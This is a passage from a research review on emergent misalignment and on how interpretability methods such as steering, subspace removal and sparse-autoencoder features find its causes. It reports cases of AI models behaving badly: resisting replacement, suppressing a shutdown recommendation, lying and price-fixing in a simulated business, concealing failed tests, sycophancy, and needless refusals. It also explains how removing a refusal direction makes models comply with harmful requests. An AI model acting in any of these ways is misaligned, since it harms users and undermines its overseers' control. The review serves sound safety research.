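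### Activations, directions and subspaces

Researchers look for the cause itself in a model's activations. A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens, and its activations are the lists of numbers it computes, one list for each token at each layer. Nadaf's model has 48 layers, and each list has 5,120 numbers, so each list is a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

A direction in this space is a list v that specifies how much to change each number relative to the others. Researchers often find a direction for misalignment by averaging the activations over misaligned answers and subtracting the average over aligned ones. If v has length 1 and h is the current list of activations, they can then intervene in two ways:

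steering: h + αv

removal: h − (h·v)v

Here α is the strength of the push, and h·v measures how far h already extends along v. For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removing the component of h along v leaves (0, 4).

A subspace consists of all the combinations of several directions. Removing a four-dimensional subspace erases everything in the activations that lies along its four directions.

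Researchers compare directions from different models using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In 5,120 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity about 0.014 away from zero, so even a modest similarity is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Directions that several misaligned models share

Soligo and colleagues (2025) extracted a direction of this kind from one misaligned model. Steering an ordinary model along it caused misalignment, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. *Actionable Activation Directions* describes these models as variants within one family, Qwen2.5, trained with different configurations.<br>

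This is close to the experiment needed to test a common-cause theory, because the researchers changed one thing inside a frozen model and many behaviors changed. The directions from models trained on different data were also similar, with cosines mostly above 0.8.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the similarity extends to other kinds of training data. They compared directions from copies of two models, Olmo and Qwen:

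| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes written as code | −0.12 |

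The format of the data mattered a great deal. Removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned, but removing the insecure-code direction from it made it more misaligned. There is therefore good evidence that models trained on bad advice share a direction, but not every misaligned model shares it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used such directions to find attention heads that misaligned models share, but they warn in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that a difference between averages can also reflect the content or style of the answers. Two models could share a cause and still yield different directions if one was trained on code and the other on conversation. This would not explain why removing the wrong direction made the medical model worse.

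Li and colleagues also found that misbehavior was strongest on questions whose activations, before any fine-tuning, were close to those of the training data. The correlation between distance and misbehavior averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. This overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the correlations were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, using the best layer for each combination. But they still show that the effect is uneven across questions.

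*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that models trained to be bad tutors in one subject were also bad tutors in other subjects, but misbehaved less on different tasks, such as writing critiques. A common cause is consistent with some of this if training also changes something specific to the trained task. It does not by itself explain why the training data should determine which other tasks are most affected.

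### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI searched for causes without choosing a single direction in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few active components, called features, from a dictionary of 2.1 million. Each feature has its own direction. The autoencoder learned these features from text of the kind used in GPT-4o's original training.

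The team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on bad answers in nine areas, including health, law, car maintenance and code. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, steered the original model with each one, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

The strongest feature, called the "toxic persona" feature, ordinarily responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. A persona is a character that a language model represents and can speak as. Steering toward the feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. Its activity also separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already more active although the misalignment score was still zero, as expected if the feature is a cause of the misbehavior.

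Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by rewarding models for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys far less about how to misbehave than thousands of written examples. The researchers took this as a hint that training draws on something the model already represents. Some of these models mentioned a different character in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy" persona.

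Most of the other nine features related to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and the features did not all produce the same misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce factual errors.

The fine-tuned models also differed in how they misbehaved. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Models that learned to cheat on coding tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive. No fine-tuned model's profile of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

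### Removing and injecting a persona subspace

The toxic persona feature and Soligo's direction both came from comparisons involving misaligned models. Nadaf instead extracted a structure from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning, then tested whether misalignment depended on that structure.

One researcher had a model write an answer and then read it twice, once with a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Since the words of the answer were identical, the difference in the model's activations reflected the description of the speaker. He used many such differences to derive a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains, including code. The subspaces overlapped by 51% on average, compared with 0.08% for random subspaces.

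He then fine-tuned the model while removing the persona subspace from its activations at every step. After fine-tuning without this removal, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. The removal reduced that rate to zero in all 83 groups of questions, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%.

In the reverse test, he injected the persona structure into the original model, which had received no harmful training. At five increasing strengths, the model gave misaligned answers 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time. A random vector of the same length had no effect. The structure was thus enough to produce misalignment by itself, and misalignment did not develop without it.

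Three models trained separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice also shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who found similar directions among models trained on advice. The exceptions they found involved code, and none of these three models was trained on code.

The removal experiment has a serious limitation: it also eliminated the narrow behavior that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, whose score fell from 0.902 to 0. Nadaf accepts that he may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, rather than a structure specific to misalignment. A model without that capacity might learn nothing from examples of bad behavior, regardless of what normally links one kind of misbehavior to another.

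When he removed the subspace after fine-tuning instead, misalignment fell by only about a third. Either the finished model has other routes to misbehavior, or removal at that stage is a weaker intervention.

Nadaf measured only one 14-billion-parameter model, although he cites a study by Drake and Eberstadt in which the same kind of removal reduced misalignment at two other model sizes. He also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code in his model. The insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and the educational versions 4.5–8.0%.

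*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on emergent misalignment in general. In its experiments, internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and showed little evidence of a stable signature. Nadaf replies that this evidence is correlational and has no chance baseline. His own interventions have matched random controls, which makes them stronger evidence about the model he studied.

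### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that the way developers train language models explains why a model would have one structure that affects its behavior on so many topics. A model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text. To predict what a character in a story will say or what a person on a web forum will write, it has to represent what that character or person is like. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, who answers users.

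In the formal version of *the persona selection model*, the first stage of training gives the language model a probability distribution over personas. Later training examples act as evidence about which persona the Assistant is. The result is still a distribution, so chance and context affect which version of the Assistant appears. That version's traits then largely determine how the system behaves.

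The second step resembles Bayes' rule:

P(persona | answer) ∝ P(persona) × P(answer | persona)

As an invented example, suppose that there are three possible personas and that the model trains on insecure code nobody asked for:

| Persona | Starting probability | Chance of writing such code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent helper | 98% | 1% | 55% | 3% |
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 28% | 71% |
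| Sarcastic | 1% | 30% | 17% | 26% |

The malicious persona becomes much more likely, and so do its other traits, including bad advice and hostile opinions. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three personas would be about equally likely to write it. The probabilities would then hardly change, which explains the result of the educational control. Real training requires many more examples, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is strictly this kind of updating.

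On this account, a model's faults correlate because the same faults occur together in characters described in its training text. The same process should link traits that have nothing to do with misbehavior, and it apparently does. A model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. A cause specific to misalignment could not explain this result.

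Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to an evil persona. In their experiments, misbehavior after fine-tuning declined with distance from the training data, but misbehavior by models prompted to act evil did not.

The result is evidence against a complete switch to one fixed character. It is weaker evidence against the persona selection model, which allows the Assistant to vary across contexts. But if a mixture of personas can explain almost any uneven pattern of misbehavior, the theory needs independent evidence about which persona is active when.

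### Does a subspace count as one cause or several?

Nadaf chose to keep four dimensions for each domain, so the size of the subspace doesn't show that it contains four causes. To tell whether there is more than one cause, we need to know whether the dimensions affect behavior separately. If they are parts of one cause, pushing along any of them should change the behaviors in the same proportions.

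Suppose one direction raises the rate of illegal advice by 30 percentage points and the rate of factual errors by 15, while another raises them by 20 and 10. Both ratios are two to one, so the two directions could be parts of one cause. If the first direction instead raised illegal advice by 30 points without changing the rate of factual errors, there would have to be at least two causes.

The second pattern is much like the one that Wang and colleagues found for the toxic persona and sarcasm features, so their results point to several causes, each affecting many behaviors. However, the comparison assumes that effects grow in proportion to how strongly a feature is steered. A single cause could fail the test if, for example, factual errors appeared only after it passed some threshold, so a careful experiment would compare the features at many steering strengths.

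Nadaf's experiments cannot show whether the subspace holds one shared cause or several independent ones, because he removed the whole subspace at once. That would eliminate misalignment in either case, just as Thomson's test scores would stop varying if someone took away all the dice. A more informative experiment would remove or inject the four directions one at a time and record a full profile of misbehavior for each.

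A single direction in a model's activations can combine several causes, as total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL. Marks and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues in which one direction for "evil" breaks down into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories.

The evidence fits a small group of related causes better than one universal cause or thousands of tiny ones. The ten features that Wang and colleagues found had more similar directions than random features do, but they were not equivalent. There could be a more general factor above them in a hierarchy, as g is above verbal and spatial ability in some models of intelligence. As with g, it would be an open question whether that factor is a cause or a summary.

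### Is a persona a goal?

A persona can cause many behaviors without representing any outcome. A sarcastic character gives bad advice about health, money and cars because that is how such a character talks, and the advice need not serve any goal. Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed" harmful behavior and distinguish it from cases in which a model pursues the wrong goal.

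A persona can have goals, though, as a character in a novel can. Marks and colleagues use "agency" to mean having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. In their example, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated business with instructions to maximize profit, and it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations to cut costs. Both actions served a single goal, but that goal came from the instructions.

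A model's statements about its goals are weaker evidence. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that training had rewarded any such goal. More likely, the model was writing something an AI character might plausibly say.

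Better evidence would come from blocking one means to an outcome and checking whether the model switches to another. Suppose a model can hide a failed test by deleting the log or by editing the report, and that it does each in 20% of runs but never both. An evaluator then makes the log impossible to delete. If a persona merely makes each behavior more likely, the model should still edit the report in about 20% of runs. If the model is trying to hide the failure, it should also edit the report in the runs where it would have deleted the log, so the rate of editing should rise toward 40%.

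The evaluator would need a further control, because a blocked action might make a model try other things at random. In a second version of the task, the user already knows about the failure, so editing the report can't hide it. A model that aims to conceal the failure should have little reason to edit the report, while a character who habitually falsifies reports might still edit it. To support the single-goal hypothesis, the same internal representation would have to drive this switching between actions on many different tasks. Changing the outcome it represents should also redirect the behavior, not just change how often it occurs.

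The main measurements of emergent misalignment score separate answers to separate questions, so they cannot provide evidence that the answers serve a common goal. If a model recommends a hitman in one conversation and praises dictators in another, nothing in those two answers indicates that they serve the same goal.

A goal could also exist outside any persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a model rewarded in training for keeping users engaged. It might learn to switch between personas until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas had that goal, and researchers who studied only the personas would miss it.

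In another reported experiment, a preference seemed to affect text outside the Assistant's own turns. The model had to complete a user's message that offered a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request for help with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more agreeable task held across many variants, including ones with heads and tails swapped, while the model from before the later stages of training gave each result a probability of about 50%. This could reflect a preference in the underlying model, or the Assistant's traits could be affecting text that the Assistant is not supposed to be writing.

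## Overlapping circuits and heuristics inside language models

The persona subspaces in misaligned models suggest that a few causes each affect many behaviors. A sampling model can explain correlated behaviors without a cause that affects all of them. In a language model, Thomson's bonds could be circuits, sets of components that together carry out some computation.

### Three behaviors and six circuits

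Suppose that six circuits vary in strength from one model to another, independently and by the same amount. The level of each behavior is the sum of the strengths of four circuits:

| Behavior | Circuits it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 5, 6, 1, 2 |

Each pair of behaviors shares two circuits, so the overlap formula gives each pair a correlation of 2 / √(4 × 4) = 0.5. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3, or 67%, of the variance. No circuit contributes to all three behaviors, but a common cause with a loading of 0.71 on each behavior would produce the same correlations.

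Suppose a researcher disables circuits 3 and 4 in every model. A then depends only on circuits 1 and 2, and B only on 5 and 6, so A and B no longer correlate. C still uses four circuits and shares two with each of the others, so its correlation with each rises to 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71. Removing a common cause would have reduced all three correlations to zero, and removing the specific part of A would have strengthened both of A's correlations. The first component still accounts for 67% of the variance, so an evaluator who tracked only the general factor would not notice the change.

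The example assumes that the circuits are independent, equally variable and additive. They are probably not independent, because the same training shapes them all and a careless grader could strengthen several at once. If every pair of circuits correlated at 0.2, A and B would still correlate at 0.33 after the removal.

Unequal variability disrupts the positive manifold less. If circuits 3 and 4 had four times the variance of the others, A and B would correlate at 0.80 and the other pairs at 0.32, so the manifold would remain but be uneven.

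The assumption that circuits' effects add up is partly realistic, because each component of a typical language model reads from a shared stream of activations and adds its output to it. But later components respond nonlinearly to the total, so one circuit's effect can depend on another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case, in which "hydra" features behind refusal stay dormant until someone suppresses earlier features. Removing a circuit could then activate a replacement and leave the behavior almost unchanged.

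### Attention heads that misaligned models share

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components in three copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned one copy on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They then studied the copies' attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

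For each fine-tuned copy of the model, the researchers first found a direction for misalignment in the activations at layer 23 of 36. They then ran the original model with one attention head's output replaced by the output of the same head in the copy, and measured how far this moved the activations toward that direction. They repeated this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and kept the five with the largest effects. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Three random lists of five would have had about 0.001 heads in common on average.

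They then reversed the replacement. While each fine-tuned copy wrote its answers, they gave its top five heads the outputs that the original model would have produced. The table shows the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No heads restored | Top five restored | Five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

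The random figures are averages over ten sets of heads from the same layers. The answers did not become less coherent. Each figure for the top five comes from 144 answers to only nine prompts, but all three differences from the random sets were statistically significant.

A single cause could produce this result, since it would have to act through some set of components. The replacement also picks up changes from earlier layers, so the heads may only pass on a signal from elsewhere. In another test, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned copy to another. On average, the transplants recovered between 59% and 119% of the heads' original effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The heads are therefore at least partly interchangeable between copies, as they would be if they carried one signal.

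Overlapping parts could also explain the findings. The copies in each pair shared seven of their top ten heads, and their full rankings correlated at between 0.46 and 0.60, so the overlap was partial. Between 11% and 23% of answers were still misaligned after the replacement, which suggests that other components contribute.

The study cannot show which of these explanations is right, because it compares three ways of producing the same measured behavior, while the sampling model is about different behaviors. A better test would restore one head at a time in a single copy and check whether deception, flattery and harmful advice always decrease in roughly the same proportions, as they should if the heads carry one cause.

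### The choice of unit

Two behaviors can share components without having much in common. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, from five models, once with whole components as the units and once with individual neurons. The components were attention heads and MLP blocks. Each MLP block processes tokens separately and contains thousands of neurons.

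With one of two extraction methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56% of the components that appeared in either. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. At the level of neurons, circuits hardly overlapped unless the tasks were closely related. Disabling a task's own circuit then lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than disabling another task's.

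A different problem with the neuron circuits was that they changed from one example of a task to the next. Components that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 89% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 4% for neurons.

These figures make it hard to say what a bond is, because the predicted correlation between tasks depends on whether components or neurons count as bonds. Two circuits of equal size with a 56% overlap of this kind share 72% of their parts, so if components were independent bonds of equal weight, unrelated tasks would correlate at about 0.72 across models. With neurons as bonds, the prediction would be close to zero. It therefore means little that the first prediction is close to the mean correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found among capability tests.

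The circuit found for a task also depends on the extraction method. When Li and Subramani used two methods to extract circuits for the same task, the circuits shared only 23% of their components, less than circuits for different tasks shared under one method.

Other studies also find less overlap than the 56% figure suggests. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) measures overlap in the connections between components and reports a median of 11% between tasks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports little overlap between arithmetic and language circuits in each of five models, but finds that circuits for similar tasks can often perform each other's tasks. A sampling model would therefore need structure in its pool of bonds, as it does for human intelligence tests.

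The heads that misaligned models share could also be general-purpose parts that almost every task needs. In one model, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six tasks, including a head that mostly attends to the beginning of the text, whatever the task. Haseeb and Tahir partly avoided this problem by restoring each head's original output instead of switching the head off, so any general work it did before the fine-tuning could continue. In a small check on 30 mathematics questions, the number of correct answers changed by at most one. Haseeb and Tahir do not claim that the heads affect only misalignment.

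### Incidental cues that trigger behavior

Heuristics can also act as bonds. Developers assemble the data for a model's later training from many separate collections, each meant to teach one kind of behavior. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also learn accidental patterns in these collections. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. The model could evidently do the sum, but something about the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

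The researchers used Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public, to trace such habits to their source. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single set of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes responds with code to questions that contain formal words like this but have nothing to do with programming.

Another collection of training examples taught Tülu 3 to push back against users. About 250 of the roughly 11,000 examples reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models without the invention examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, the false denials became less common.

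Leaving out the whole collection also lowered the background rate of denials, so the fault seems to have had at least two causes, a narrow rule about inventions and a broader tendency to contradict the user. Other faults could share the broader tendency without sharing the narrow rule, as a sampling model requires. But the researchers changed the training data, not the model's internal components, so they did not show that the two causes are separate circuits.

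Cues can also make the scores on two tests correlate. When the team rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of one of Tülu 3's training sets, the model's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2, hardly changed. If an evaluator writes tests of flattery and cheating from one template, both tests might trigger the same rule, and their scores would then correlate even if flattery and cheating otherwise had nothing in common. Rewriting each test in several unrelated styles would show how much of the correlation depends on the template.

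The researchers also ran an automated search for prompts that make newer models misbehave. For Haiku 4.5, 100% of the prompts meant to cause needless refusals succeeded, but only 12% of those meant to make the model ignore a user's other needs, such as support when distressed. For Gemini 3, the figures were 13% and 88%. The search was looking for failures, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Still, if all such faults had one cause, a model prone to one of these two should usually be prone to the other.

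### Sycophancy

Researchers often treat sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, as a single trait. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* by separating three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, a model repeats a user's false claim even though it answers correctly when asked a neutral question. In genuine agreement, the model repeats a claim that is true. In sycophantic praise, it gives the user exaggerated compliments.

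They found a direction for each behavior and steered models along it. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward sycophantic agreement changed its rate by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviors averaged 1.0 point. The effects were less separate in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering toward praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behavior by up to 7.9.

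In the early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, their similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general first and to separate true from false agreement later. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer.

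These results are compatible with earlier researchers' success in steering sycophancy with one direction, because one direction can increase two behaviors that have separate representations. Suppose that agreement and praise have perpendicular directions of equal length. A direction extracted from examples of both would be the average of the two, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, so steering along it would increase both behaviors. Successful steering with one direction is therefore weak evidence that sycophancy has one cause.

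Being able to steer flattery and agreement with false claims separately does not rule out a common cause, such as a desire to please, because steering may change only the part specific to one behavior. Vennemeyer and colleagues also built their examples so that praise and agreement varied independently, which could hide a cause that normally produces them together. Their results still show that a developer could suppress flattery without making a model less likely to endorse false claims.

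### Refusal

Refusal is a useful comparison because earlier work found one direction that strongly affected it. Removing the direction made models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Joad and colleagues extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related responses, including refusals of hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. Pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4–0.6, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular.

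Such cosines could arise with or without a common core. If each direction combined the same core with a part of its own, and the core and these parts were all perpendicular and equally long, any two directions would have a cosine of 0.5. The six circuits in the earlier example would give A, B and C the same cosines without a core, if the circuits were perpendicular directions of equal length. The angles between directions, like the correlations between test scores, are therefore consistent with both explanations.

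To distinguish the two, researchers have to look at which features the directions share. Joad and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features shared across the kinds of refusal, along with a larger set that appeared in only one or a few kinds, such as the features behind legal disclaimers. Refusal thus seems to have both a common cause and more specialized ones.

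The cosines may exaggerate how similar the directions are. Most of the directions are the average activation for one kind of refused request minus the average for a shared pool of harmless requests. Subtracting the same average from each makes the directions more alike.

Evidence also suggests that some kinds of refusal can change separately. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports that in Gemma-2-9B-IT, the direction for refusing harmful requests is about 75 degrees from the direction for refusals that concern the model itself. Removing either direction selectively reduced the corresponding kind of refusal.

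### The influence of the surroundings

If cue-driven rules cause much of a model's misbehavior, details irrelevant to any goal should still affect it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with more than 600,000 runs of 23 models. They built 11 simulated situations in which a model could act against people's wishes. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages could suppress a recommendation to discontinue the assistant.

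The team independently varied 12 features of these situations. Six were strategic, such as a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goal and people's goals, and whether the misbehavior would achieve its purpose. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text and instructions about acting independently. The strategic features accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in misbehavior that the 12 features explained, and for most models the share was between 30% and 70%.

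This does not mean that goals cause half of the misbehavior. A strategic feature can also be a cue, since a model trained on many stories about threatened AIs may resist replacement because the characters in those stories do. Some of the other features are also relevant to goals, because an instruction to act independently can change what a model tries to do.

The most informative feature is whether the misbehavior would work. A model that misbehaves to bring about an outcome should do so less when the action wouldn't work, but this feature had only small effects. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. They caution that the models may not have understood whether the action would work, because descriptions of this feature tended to be subtler than those of threats and conflicts.

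Stated goals had a clearer influence. Of the significant effects from giving a model a goal or introducing a conflict, 92% were increases in misbehavior. That fits a model that pursues goals from its instructions, but it is not evidence that the model carries a hidden goal from task to task. The results may not apply to ordinary use, because the situations at first produced almost no misbehavior and the researchers revised them until it appeared.

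### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed an early version of the many-heuristics view in a September 2022 post about human values (dated by LessWrong's *Shard Theory* page). They called the basic units shards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), describes a shard as an influence on decisions that past rewards have formed and certain contexts activate. For example, if a person finds a friend's smile rewarding, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, and makes them more likely in similar situations.

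A shard can be more than a heuristic because it may favor an outcome, such as the friend's happiness, in the contexts that activate it. A language model might have one shard that produces flattery when users share their writing and another that produces cheating when a test keeps failing. Both could use the same representation of approval without forming a single goal that operates in every context. But the theory is hard to test because it was proposed without a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network.

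### Can heuristics come to act like a goal?

Critics of the many-heuristics view argue that training can turn a collection of heuristics into something that acts like a goal. A cue that predicts reward on one kind of task may fail on another. Suppose each cue has an 80% chance of remaining useful each time developers add a new kind of task. After ten additions, only 11% of cues would still work on every kind of task, and after thirty, about 0.1%. A representation of the reward itself would work on every kind, so broader training should increasingly favor it.

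The parts could also become more goal-directed. According to LessWrong's page on shard theory, shards in large networks could be intelligent enough to negotiate with one another. A shard that plans ahead might steer the system away from situations that activate competing shards, which would then be reinforced less. In that case, a sampling model might correctly describe how the misbehavior began, even though a single goal drove the finished system.

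Defenders can reply that a network can learn many local rules and which cues call for each, and that this may earn as much reward in training as a general goal would. Harmful rules can also survive further training. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 associated LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, with a mathematics program that it could not run. Adding LaTeX to questions made the model use the program 50% more often and invent the program's output, which lowered accuracy. The habit persisted through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

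This example shows that training does not always remove a counterproductive heuristic, but Tülu 3 is a small model by current standards, and longer training might have removed it. If more capable models were more goal-directed, strategic features should predict their misbehavior better. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear trend like this when they divided their models into four groups by capability.

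More capable models seemed more sensitive to conflicts between their goals and people's. The effect was especially large in recent Claude models, but much of it came from one situation in which they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending a requested email. The most capable group included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so the study doesn't show whether the broader training of later models has made strategic features more important.

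## How training or prompting one behavior changes others

If a language model's faults share a cause or promote one another, strengthening one of them should change the others. Hunter and colleagues measured these changes, which they call spillover, for 24 traits, including sycophancy, power-seeking and caring about animals. They produced a separate response matrix for each model and method.

### Ten spillover matrices

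The researchers strengthened traits in four ways. They gave the model a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for the trait, showed it eight sample answers that displayed the trait, fine-tuned it on 50 sample answers, or used reinforcement learning to reward the trait. Only the last two methods changed the model's weights. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (from before its developer turned it into an assistant) and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Some methods did not apply to every model, which left ten matrices.

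Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

S(A→B) = B's score after strengthening A − B's score before

with both scores converted to log-odds and divided by B's standard deviation. Log-odds stretch the ends of the scale, so a rise from 10 to 20 counts about twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60.

The researchers excluded 24 of 240 attempts because the target trait hardly changed. In the rest, the other traits typically changed by about a quarter as much as the target, and by more when the target changed more. This ratio ignores the direction of the changes and includes any side effects of the method, so it doesn't estimate how strongly the traits are coupled. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on examples meant to bring out no particular trait changed the traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

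The researchers then tried to predict the spillover from fine-tuning. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the predicted and actual values:

| Prediction based on | Correlation with fine-tuning spillover |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average spillover from training other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
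| Claude Opus 5.5's best forecast | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on no particular trait | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecast of its own changes | 0.24 |
| The reverse effect, from B to A | 0.18 |

Hunter and colleagues did not set out to test sampling, mutualism or network models, so any conclusions we draw about these mechanisms from their matrices are inferences.

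### Drift

Drift, the average spillover from training other traits, predicts a result without using any information about the target trait. For example, training on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. Training on spitefulness, which seems like the opposite, raised them by 1.2 and 0.65.

Drift looks like the effect of a common cause, because altering such a cause shifts all the traits in fixed proportions, whatever the experimenter was trying to change. But the cause doesn't have to be related to misbehavior. Qwen3.5-9B drifted toward its base version. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two versions. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that the developer trained into the model. If so, the common cause is how much of that earlier training survives.

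Losing the assistant character is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a base model, which had no such character to lose, on 24 traits. The resulting shifts in its activations all had positive cosine similarities with one another, and a shared direction made up about half the length of each.

### Three factors

Hunter and colleagues also factor-analyzed 19 of the traits across 73 to 89 altered versions of each model. They first subtracted the average spillover for each method, so drift could not produce the factors. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance, and closely matching factors appeared in all three models:

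| Factor | Traits with the strongest loadings |
|---|---|
| 1 | Narcissism (0.86), claiming superintelligence (0.85), risk-taking (0.83), power-seeking (0.81), sycophancy (0.73) |
| 2 | Agreeableness (0.88), caring about the user (0.83), punitiveness (−0.68) |
| 3 | Honesty and humility (0.92), cooperation (0.78), rule-based ethics (0.75) |

This suggests that several causes remain once drift is removed. A broader cause could still lie behind them, because the method, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, could not have detected a general factor. The number of factors is also uncertain. A standard test supported four for Nemotron, but only one or two when applied to just the fine-tuned versions.

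Self-preservation did not load substantially on any factor; its strongest loading was −0.07. This result, like Petrova and Burden's similar one across different developers' models, is evidence against a long-term goal being the main source of the models' faults. However, training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of any apparently harmless trait on a harmful one.

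### Asymmetric spillover

Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Such asymmetries were common, so the effect in one direction poorly predicted the effect in the other. They fit a mutualism model with directed couplings, in which honesty affects narcissism more than narcissism affects honesty.

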